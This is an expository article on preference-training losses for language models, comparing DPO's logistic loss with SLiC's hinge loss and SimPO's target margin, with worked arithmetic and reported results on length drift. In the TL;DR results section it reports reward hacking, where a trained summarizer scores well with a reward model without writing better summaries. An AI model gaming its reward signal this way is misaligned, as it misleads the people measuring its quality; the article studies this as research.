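# Hinge and target-margin losses for preference training: SLiC, SimPO and hard cutoffs

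## Preference pairs, margins, and why the usual loss never reaches zero

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, applied once the model can already answer questions. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompts, has people or another model pick the better response in each pair, and adjusts the parameters so that the better one gains probability relative to the worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, does this with a single loss function and no reinforcement learning, and it has become a standard method. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, however wide the gap gets. Other losses set a threshold or a target for the gap. SLiC uses a hinge, which is exactly zero once the gap reaches a set size. SimPO subtracts a target from the gap but keeps DPO's logistic curve, so the gradient from a pair shrinks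 as the gap grows but never reaches zero. The effect of a threshold or target on training depends first on how the loss measures the gap.

### One pair, three margins

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, the chosen one y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so its log-probability is a sum:

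log π(y | x) = Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the model. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so a longer response usually has a lower log-probability, regardless of its quality.

Suppose the prompt is "Which city is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "It is Canberra." with four tokens, and the rejected response is "Sydney." with two. Partway through training, the model gives each chosen token a probability of 0.5 and each rejected token 0.4. The reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, gives each chosen token 0.4 and each rejected token 0.5. Real token probabilities vary far more, but uniform ones keep the arithmetic short.

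The margin is how much higher the model scores the chosen response than the rejected one, and there are three common scores.

| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −2.773 | −1.833 | −0.940 |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.693 | −0.916 | +0.223 |
| Summed log-probability relative to the reference model | +0.893 | −0.446 | +1.339 |

The model still ranks the wrong answer first by summed score, but it ranks the right one slightly ahead per token, and it has moved a good way toward the right answer relative to the reference model. Scores can also combine these adjustments, as in the length-normalized DPO loss in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which divides each reference-relative score by the response's length and would make the margin here 0.446.

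The disagreement also occurs in real training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. DPO works on the reference-relative margin, which compares the model with the version it started from. A model can improve on that version for a pair and still give the rejected response a higher probability.

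### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The model gives each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when y⁺ scores 2 points higher.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, joined this to the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize the score minus β times the model's divergence from the reference model. The best model for that objective has a known form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two responses to one prompt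 that term cancels. The gap in hidden scores is therefore β times the reference-relative margin, and no separate model of the scores is necessary. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(m), with m = β [log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))]

The quantity m is the scaled margin. Since the derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), the gradient with respect to the parameters is

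∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The bracket gives the direction of the update, pushing the chosen response's likelihood up and the rejected one's down. The gradient weight σ(−m) sets how hard the loss pushes in that direction. Training starts with the model equal to the reference model, so every pair begins with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, and the weight decays as the margin grows, as in the linearized account of DPO in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

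| Scaled margin m | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Loss | Reference-relative margin if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 100 |

This fading already limits how much each pair changes the model, and the limit is necessary. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, so that every pair kept counting equally, the model could degenerate.

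β determines how far the model must move before a pair's gradient shrinks. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a scaled margin of 2 means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly half a billion, yet the weight on the pair's gradient is still about a quarter of its initial value. If both responses are 200 tokens long, reaching that margin takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each chosen token and a 5% fall for each rejected one. For two short answers, it takes a drastic change in the token probabilities.

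### Why no finite margin is best

For a single pair, the loss −log σ(m) keeps decreasing as the margin m grows, however large m already is.

The logistic loss has a finite best margin only when judges disagree and the data record the disagreement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that if a fraction η of judges prefer the first response, a scaled margin of log(η/(1 − η)) minimizes the expected loss. This margin is 1.39 for η = 0.8, 4.6 for η = 0.99, and infinite for η = 1. Preference datasets commonly hold one label per pair. The observed fraction for the winning response is then always 1, even if one judge in five would have picked the other.

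More labels help only slowly. If a population splits 80 to 20, five judges drawn from it will all side with the majority about a third of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when the data make a preference look certain, the optimal model under DPO gives the rejected response a probability of zero. This happens for any positive β, even though β is meant to keep the model near the reference. They suggest that the older two-stage procedure suffers less from this in practice because its separate reward model never fits the data well enough for its scores to become infinite.

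All this assumes that the model can satisfy every label at once, which is impossible on some datasets. If the labels put A above B, B above C and C above A for the same prompt, the three margins must sum to zero, because each is a difference of two scores, so they cannot all be positive. The logistic loss on those three pairs is lowest when every margin is zero. Without such conflicts, a model with billions of parameters has more than enough capacity to rank some tens of thousands of pairs correctly.

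Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed that situation for a linear model in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. A parameter vector w gives example n the margin w·xₙ, and the data are separable, meaning that some vector w\* gives every example a positive margin. The gradient of the logistic loss is then nonzero at every finite w, because its inner product with w\* is a sum of negative terms, each the loss's negative slope at one example times that example's positive margin under w\*. Gradient descent with small enough steps still drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if w and every example's margin grow without bound.

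Their main theorem gives the pace:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of training steps, ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine (the separator that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples), and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm appears because the gradient weight σ(−m) is close to e⁻ᵐ at large margins, and a margin that grows at a rate proportional to e⁻ᵐ takes time proportional to eᵐ to reach m. Getting from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as long as getting to 5. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins.

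Unlimited growth is not necessarily harmful. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epoch 50 and the end, the norm of its last layer doubled and its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but its error rate on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The classifier made fewer mistakes, though it was more confident in the ones that remained. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have kept a worse classifier.

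### From linear models to language models

A language model is not linear in its parameters, but we can treat it as linear near its starting point. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) replaces the DPO margin with its first-order approximation. DPO then becomes logistic regression with the bracket in the gradient formula as the input, and the theorem applies if the pairs are separable.

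Sasaki and Sato tested the theorem's prediction that a few hard pairs come to dominate by adding up each pair's gradient weight over real training runs on 1,000 pairs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 10% of pairs with the largest totals held 12% of the weight after one epoch and 52% after three. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 11% to 44%. These figures are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that training gets close to the theorem's limit, because any weight that shrinks as the model learns a pair would produce some concentration. Sasaki and Sato also warn that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

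The theorem also concerns plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), Adam run on the whole dataset at each step approaches a different widest-gap solution, and does so faster. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that with one example per step, the solution Adam approaches depends on the dataset.

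Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, makes a larger difference. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result by Xie and Li that if Adam with weight decay converges, it converges to a candidate optimum of the loss under a cap on parameter size. This cap prevents the margins from growing forever.

Real runs also end, often after one to three epochs and with a learning rate that has decayed close to zero, so preference training does not approach the limit in which the margin becomes infinite. The gradient formula still applies because it needs neither that limit nor a linear approximation. It shows that at any finite margin, a pair that the model already ranks correctly still contributes to the update.

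### Over-optimization, and a test for stopping points

Over-optimization occurs when further training improves the training measure while judged quality falls. The term comes from work on reward models, where a language model learns to score highly with an imperfect reward model. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it also deteriorates, in many runs before the end of the first epoch.

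The simplest explanation is that the loss keeps pushing on pairs the model has already learned. That can't be the whole cause, because the model sees each pair at most once during the first epoch.

There are still reasons to want a loss that reaches zero once a pair's margin is large enough. A single label is weak evidence and doesn't seem enough to justify an unlimited change. Widening a margin that is already large enough also moves the model further from the reference model, for no obvious benefit. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat DPO and SLiC as a logistic and a hinge loss on the same margin. They observe that on separable pairs the logistic loss drives the model's prediction towards infinity, and that the hinge loss alleviates this. The image classifier is a reason for caution, because continuing to widen the margin did some good there.

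After a pair crosses the threshold, gradients from elsewhere in the loss may still change the model's probabilities for its responses. Pairs below the threshold keep moving the parameters, and because all pairs share those parameters, the pairs above it are affected too. Other terms of the loss can also contribute gradient, such as the supervised term in SLiC, which raises the probability of a given good response regardless of the margin.

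It may also affect quantities that the margin ignores. The margin is one number computed from two probabilities, and both can rise or fall together without changing it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one zero. This model already minimizes the DPO loss, so raising the 0.1 would not reduce the loss further.

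A finite target also leaves open whether the two probabilities rise or fall. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, and a target that requires the chosen response to become 20 times as likely as the rejected one. The target is met if the probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.02, but also if they collapse to 0.001 and 0.00005 (the paper prints the last figure as 0.0002, which would make the ratio 5). A loss computed from the margin alone has the same value in both cases.

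## SLiC: a hinge loss on whole-response probabilities

SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, applies a hinge loss to the probabilities of whole responses. Researchers at Google developed it in 2022 for summarization and similar tasks, without using human preferences. A 2023 version, SLiC-HF (for human feedback), trained on preference pairs and came out in the same month as DPO. The SLiC experiments are now dated, since the models had 50 million to 11 billion parameters and mostly wrote short summaries. One run is still directly relevant to stopping points, because the model's summaries kept getting longer while its hinge loss fell.

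### The 2022 procedure

A language model often gives its highest probability to a text that isn't the best it can write. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, blamed the training data. Most datasets hold one target text for each input, and ordinary training raises the probability of that text without comparing two outputs. One symptom appears in beam search, which generates text by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Beyond a certain number, keeping more of them makes the results worse, although it should help.

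SLiC adds a stage after fine-tuning. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on inputs paired with human-written reference texts.
2. Generate several candidate texts for each training input with the fine-tuned model. Most of the tests used beam search with 15 candidates.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference text.
4. Continue training with a calibration loss, which moves probability towards the more similar candidates, plus λ times a regularizer, which keeps the model close to the fine-tuned one.

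The similarity score compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. It matches spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens in each text to the closest spans in the other and combines the results. Zhao and colleagues chose this score over ROUGE, a standard count of the words and phrases that two texts share, because they evaluated the finished models with ROUGE and wanted to avoid training on the same measure. Training with their score gave a gain of 3.20% over the fine-tuned model, compared with 3.26% for ROUGE.

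The SLiC paper tries two regularizers. The first, cross-entropy, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, −log P(reference text). The second, KL divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities along the reference text have moved from those of the fine-tuned model.

### Four calibration losses

In the formulas below, y⁺ is the more similar of two candidates, s is a candidate's similarity score, and P is the probability of a whole text given the input. The list-rank loss numbers the candidates from most to least similar. The constant δ sets the threshold. (The original paper writes β for it, which has nothing to do with the β in DPO.)

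| Loss | Formula | Threshold for a pair | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | max(0, δ − log P(y⁺) + log P(y⁻)) | δ | 4.27% |
| Margin | max(0, δ(s⁺ − s⁻) − log P(y⁺) + log P(y⁻)) | δ times the quality gap | 3.63% |
| List rank | sum over i < j of max(0, δ(j − i) − log P(yᵢ) + log P(yⱼ)) | δ times the difference in rank | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | −Σᵢ sᵢ P(yᵢ) / Σⱼ P(yⱼ) | none | 3.47% |

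The gains are relative increases in average ROUGE for a 500-million-parameter model on four summarization datasets.

The margin loss scales its threshold with the quality gap. At δ = 10, a pair whose similarity scores differ by 0.3 has a threshold of 3, and one whose scores differ by 0.02 has a threshold of 0.2, so near ties stop contributing to the loss sooner. The fixed threshold did better, although scaling seems sensible because a near tie is weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues take the result to mean that the order of the candidates matters more than how similar each one is to the reference text.

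The expected-reward loss has no threshold. With two candidates, its gradient weight is q(1 − q) times the similarity gap, where q is the better candidate's share of their combined probability. The weight shrinks as q approaches 1 but never reaches zero. This loss still scored within 0.02 points of list rank, which has thresholds, so the comparison provides little evidence that the threshold itself helps.

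The differences are small. The rank loss with cross-entropy gained 4.27% in this comparison but 4.06% in another, which used the same learning rate and δ for every run. On one of the four datasets, a collection of Reddit stories, the rank loss had the lowest single-word ROUGE score of the four losses.

Training without the regularizer also kept about 85% of the gain. The rank loss alone gained 3.48%, compared with 4.06% with cross-entropy and 4.09% with KL divergence. There may have been little for the regularizer to restrain, because the model had generated both texts in each pair and the hinge loss fell to zero once they were in the right order by a wide enough margin.

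Training on summed log-probabilities also apparently taught the model to compensate for length in its own probabilities. Beam search normally needs length normalization, because a sum of log-probabilities favours short texts. Turning off normalization cut the fine-tuned model's score by 5.15%, but reduced the calibrated model's gain only from 3.42% to 3.31%.

### SLiC-HF and its threshold

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the rank loss and replaced similarity with human preference. For one preference pair, the loss is

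L = max(0, δ − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x)) − λ log P(y_ref | x)

The first term is a hinge on the margin in summed log-probability. The second is a supervised term, where y_ref is either the human-written reference text or the best of the model's own candidates. The loss uses no reference model. A KL divergence term had worked about as well as cross-entropy in the earlier tests, but it needs a second copy of the model.

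Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1.0, so the hinge loss falls to zero once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The final runs in 2022 had used a threshold of 10, which requires a ratio of about 22,000. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from an overlapping team, used a hinge equivalent to a threshold of 20. A hinge loss is linear below its threshold, so if few margins reach 20, the loss behaves as though it had no threshold.

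*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what δ does when margins reach it. In a toy experiment, it trained a model of the distribution of a single number on simulated preferences, with δ between 0 and 2. δ limited how far apart the log-probabilities of any two outcomes could move, which smoothed the learned distribution. When each pair has one fixed label, the hinge doesn't impose this limit, because it never reduces a margin that has exceeded δ.

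SLiC's loss on raw probabilities is still used as a baseline. *AMaPO* (2025) lists it with the chosen response as the text in the supervised term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) documents that the hinge option in TRL, a common library for preference training, instead measures the margin relative to a reference model.

### One pair through an update

In this example, two summaries have 40 tokens each and the threshold is 1.0. One update, much larger than a real one, moves the pair past the threshold.

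| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| log P(chosen) | −42.0 | −41.1 |
| log P(rejected) | −41.5 | −42.3 |
| Margin | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Hinge loss | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gradient weight of the hinge | 1 | 0 |
| log P(reference text) | −38.0 | −37.9 |
| Supervised term | 38.0λ | 37.9λ |

Before the update, the hinge loss is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Its gradient is −[∇ log P(y⁺) − ∇ log P(y⁻)], which has the same direction as in DPO and a weight of 1. The weight would still be 1 at a margin of 0.9. DPO's logistic weight would fall smoothly from 0.62 at a scaled margin of −0.5 to 0.29 at 0.9.

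The probabilities don't have to change much. The chosen summary gains 0.9 in log-probability, or about 2.3% in the probability of each token, and the rejected one loses slightly less. The margin ends at 1.2, and the extra 0.2 stays because the hinge loss has no slope above a margin of 1.

After the update, the pair's only remaining gradient is −λ∇ log P(y_ref). The supervised term keeps raising the probability of the reference text and would stop only if that probability reached 1. If the reference text resembles the rejected summary more than the chosen one, this may bring the margin back below 1.0, and the hinge then returns at full weight. The balance between the two terms depends on λ and on the other examples. When the model has just been fine-tuned on the same reference texts, the gradients from those texts largely cancel on average, so at first the supervised term mainly keeps the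 model close to where fine-tuning left it.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much training on a pair would affect performance on held-out pairs. With a reference-relative hinge, this estimate is zero for every pair past the threshold.

The two responses in a real pair rarely have equal lengths, and with summed log-probabilities the starting margin depends on those lengths. Suppose each token has an average log-probability of −1. If the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 30, the margin starts at −10 and must rise by 11 before the hinge loss reaches zero. If the lengths are swapped, the margin starts at +10 and the loss is zero unless the margin later falls below 1. Under DPO, both pairs would start with a margin of zero.

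Dumoulin and colleagues measured this bias with models of English sentences. When they used summed log-probability to simulate a judge, a sentence of at most 20 tokens beat one of at least 30 with an average probability of 99%. The probability was still 97% with a model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. With average log-probability per token, the figures fell to 36% and 5%.

### Results on Reddit summaries

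SLiC-HF's experiments used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had collected about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of these posts. The summaries they compared came from several versions of their models, baselines and the original posters.

Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons in two ways. The direct variant trains on the human-labelled pairs. In the sample-and-rank variant, the fine-tuned model writes eight new summaries of each post, and a ranking model with 11 billion parameters picks the winners in a knockout tournament, which yields seven pairs. The ranking model was trained on the same human comparisons and agreed with 73% of the held-out human labels. Zhao and colleagues also tried a reward model, which scores one summary at a time and agreed with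 71%.

The model that wrote the summaries had 770 million parameters. The ranking model also judged the results by comparing each summary with the human-written one. In the three SLiC-HF runs in this table, the supervised term used the human-written summaries.

| Training | Mean words | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
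| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

All three SLiC-HF runs beat imitation of good summaries by a wide margin, so the comparison with a worse summary clearly helps. The evidence that sample-and-rank beats the direct variant is less convincing. In the run that scored 86.21%, the same ranking model supplied the training labels and evaluated the result. With labels from the reward model, sample-and-rank scored slightly below the direct variant.

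Human raters provided a more independent test. Given four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the sample-and-rank SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time, against 13% for the human-written summary and 5% each for two models without SLiC-HF. Zhao and colleagues also compared their model with one of about 6 billion parameters that Stiennon and colleagues had trained by PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that optimizes a language model against a reward model. Raters found the two teams' fine-tuned models about equally good before preference training. Afterwards, they preferred SLiC-HF to PPO by 66% to 34% when SLiC-HF's labels came from the ranking model, and by 56% to 44% when they came from the reward model, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

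Length may explain part of that win. The SLiC-HF summaries averaged 37 and 38 words in the two comparisons, while the PPO summaries averaged 33. Zhao and colleagues describe the two methods as similar when the summaries are of similar length. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that length accounted for about a third of their largest PPO model's advantage over supervised training.

A later test of the direct variant makes automatic win rates look even less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues trained models with SLiC's hinge and with DPO on the same human-labelled TL;DR pairs. SLiC's win rate was 86.9% and DPO's was 84.4% when a reward model trained on human comparisons was the judge. The rates were only 60.5% for SLiC and 67.7% for DPO when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the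 trained model scores well with the reward model without writing better summaries.

They had also dropped the supervised term. In the sample-and-rank setting, raising its weight from 0 to 500 changed the win rate measured by the judge by only half a percentage point. This is hard to reconcile with the loss as written, since at 500 the supervised term should dominate the hinge.

### The length drift in the direct variant

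In the direct variant, Zhao and colleagues saw the calibration loss fall as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and did not settle at a stable length. Sample-and-rank converged reliably. The direct variant's 41-word average comes from a checkpoint they selected with the ranking model while the summaries were still getting longer.

Their hypothesis concerns who wrote the training pairs. In the direct variant, other models and people wrote the summaries, many of which the model being trained may rarely produce. The hinge loss changes the relative probability of two such summaries but doesn't directly constrain what the model writes instead. In sample-and-rank, the fine-tuned model writes both summaries, so lowering the probability of a bad one affects something the model was likely to write.

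The contrast between the variants supports this, but they also differ in other ways. Sample-and-rank uses labels from a model and has far more data, with seven pairs for each of about 117,000 posts, versus 64,000 human comparisons.

The good examples in the direct run don't seem long enough to explain the drift toward longer summaries. The human-written summaries in the supervised term averaged 27 words, and further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries produced an average of only 31. The hinge loss is a more likely cause. To make a long summary more probable, training has to lower the probability of stopping at each earlier point, and this change can carry over to other posts. Summing log-probabilities also favors length, because pairs with a much longer chosen summary start far below the threshold and contribute at full weight, while many pairs with a shorter one start above it and contribute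 nothing. This follows from the formula, though SLiC-HF includes no experiment that isolates the effect. It could also help explain why summaries grew under sample-and-rank, but not why their length settled there.

The drift shows that a threshold on the margin is not enough to make the model's behaviour settle. The average hinge loss can fall while a property of the generated text that the loss doesn't measure keeps changing. But the drift doesn't show that the model kept changing after its pairs had passed the threshold. The average loss can fall while some pairs are still below 1.0, and without a count of those active pairs, they could have caused all of the drift. The supervised term could also have contributed, since it was active throughout.

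The drift also does not show that a hinge is worse than a loss without a stopping point, because similar drift occurs with DPO's logistic loss. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the TL;DR comparisons. The preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 and 35.2 in length, but the model's own summaries were about twice as long. The score that DPO implicitly assigns to a response had little relation to length on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the score's variance on the model's own outputs across their experiments. This fits the SLiC-HF hypothesis that the problem comes from texts unlike the training pairs.

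Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of score mattered more than the shape of the loss. On the human-labelled TL;DR pairs, measuring the hinge's margin relative to a reference model raised the win rate, as judged by a language model, from 60.5% to 66.6%, close to DPO's 67.7%. Keeping the margin in raw log-probability but training on the model's own samples raised it from 60.5% to 67.3%.

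## SimPO: a target margin on average token probabilities

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. It subtracts a target γ from the scaled margin between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, inside the same logistic loss that DPO uses. The gradient stays nonzero after the margin passes γ, and raising γ makes the gradient larger at every margin.

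### Building the loss

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO around a mismatch in DPO: a finished model writes its answers without a reference model, and methods such as beam search commonly rank candidate texts by average log-probability. SimPO uses that average, multiplied by a scale β, as the score:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and dividing by it is the length normalization. Training without a reference model also takes less time and memory. In one comparison on Llama 3, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU.

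The scaled margin is Δr = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), and the ordinary logistic loss on it would be −log σ(Δr). The second step subtracts the target:

L = −log σ(Δr − γ), with γ > 0

SimPO's margin γ is similar to the constant for home advantage in sports versions of the Bradley-Terry formula. It favors the rejected response, so the chosen one needs a lead of γ to have even odds of winning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier loss, used for Llama 2's reward model, that subtracts a margin in the same place. That margin comes from human ratings, so it varies from pair to pair.

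Part of the SimPO loss can be derived in the same way as DPO's. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses. The same steps as for DPO then give a score of α log π(y | x), where α is the size of the bonus. This justifies using a summed log-probability without a reference model, but not dividing by length or subtracting γ, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as empirical modifications.

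For the two answers about Australia's capital, the average margin was 0.223. With β = 2 and γ = 1, Δr is 0.446 and the loss is −log σ(−0.554), or about 1.01. The chosen answer already scores higher, but its lead is less than half the target margin.

### How the target changes the gradient

Differentiating the loss gives

∇L = −β · σ(γ − Δr) · [(1/|y⁺|) ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

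The gradient weight is σ(γ − Δr). The table compares it with the weight of a hinge loss on the same scaled margin.

| Scaled margin Δr | Weight with γ = 0 | Weight with γ = 1 | Hinge with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00091 | 0 |

A pair at the target always has a weight of 0.5, as every pair does at the start of DPO training. Beyond the target, the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. Each weight in the γ = 1 column equals the γ = 0 weight at a margin 1 lower, so raising γ increases the weight at every margin.

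For well-separated pairs, the weight is close to exp(γ − Δr). Raising γ from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the weight on such a pair by nearly e, or 2.7, as if the learning rate for that pair had risen by the same factor. In the linear setting that Soudry and colleagues analysed, the margins would still grow without bound, and a pair would reach any given large margin sooner.

The target also affects the start of training. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out that SimPO's ratio between the two responses starts near exp(γ) instead of 1. This puts the initial weight near σ(γ), which is about 0.73 for γ = 1 and 0.83 for γ = 1.6. The weight isn't exactly σ(γ) because, without a reference model, the initial margin isn't exactly zero. It starts lower for pairs the model already ranks correctly and higher for pairs it ranks wrongly.

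SimPO keeps pushing the chosen response further ahead after its lead reaches the target of γ/β, though descriptions of the loss often blur the difference between a target and a threshold where the push stops. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which studies confident false statements by language models, describes a push that persists until the lead is at least γ/β, but the gradient formula in the same paper gives a weight of 0.5 at that lead. For the push to stop there, the logistic curve has to become a hinge. This happens in the limit where β grows and γ/β stays fixed, and RePO, a later loss, is that limit.

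### The target in nats

Log-probabilities are in nats, and a gap of 1 nat means that one probability is e times the other. Dividing γ by β converts the target into nats per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is 0.5 nats per token, so the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities must be 1.65 times that of the rejected response's. For two 400-token responses, this is a gap of 200 nats in total log-probability, or a factor of about 10⁸⁷ in probability. In SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 1 nat for the whole response. Their summaries were short, but even for two 50-token summaries the SimPO target would be 25 nats.

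Meng and colleagues tuned β and γ separately for four settings, based on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Setting | β | γ | Target per token | Total for two 400-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 nats | 320 nats |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 nats | 48 nats |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 nats | 200 nats |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 nats | 224 nats |

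The values of β are also hard to compare across methods. A β of 2 is twenty times DPO's common 0.1, but for 400-token responses SimPO multiplies the summed log-probability by only 2/400, or 0.005. The scaled margin must increase by 2 to move the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12. In SimPO that is 1 nat per token, or 400 nats in total, while in DPO at β = 0.1 it is 20 nats. SimPO's gradient on each token is smaller because it is also divided by 400, but the summed margin must grow much more before the gradient fades.

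When the two responses differ in length, the target doesn't correspond to a single fixed difference in summed log-probability. Suppose a 400-token chosen response averages −0.8 nats per token and a 200-token rejected one averages −1.3. The average margin is 0.5, exactly the target. But the sums are −320 and −260, so the model still gives the full chosen response a far lower probability than the full rejected one.

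### What length normalization prevents and what it leaves open

Summed log-probabilities give the shorter response in a pair a head start. With averages, two responses of similar predictability start level whatever their lengths.

Normalization also changes how the gradient is divided among tokens. DPO weights every token in a response by the same factor, so a 400-token response contributes four times as many terms to the gradient as a 100-token one, and long responses can dominate an update. SimPO divides each response's gradient by its length, so tokens in the shorter response of a pair get a stronger push. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the loss pushes each chosen token up four times as hard as it pushes each rejected token down.

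Meng and colleagues also trained a version of SimPO without length normalization on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with ranked responses. The standard model had positive average-score margins across the whole range of length differences, but the version without normalization had negative margins when the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one. This fits the bias of summed scores toward shorter responses. When the chosen response is shorter, its summed score is usually already higher, so the pair gets little weight in training. When it is longer, the loss has to raise the probabilities of its tokens until its summed score exceeds that of the rejected response.

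That compensation makes the model favour long texts. On held-out responses, Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between average log-probability and length, which would be 1 if longer responses always had higher averages. It was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The model's correlation before preference training was similar to SimPO's, so SimPO seems to have added little length bias.

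The correlation is measured on given texts, though, and is a poor guide to how much a model writes. DPO models had a higher correlation than SimPO models but generally wrote shorter answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's in the Mistral-Base setting, 21% longer in Mistral-Instruct, 13% longer in Llama-3-Base and 3% shorter in Llama-3-Instruct. Normalization removes an incentive to raise the probability of long texts, but no term in the loss limits the length of the model's answers.

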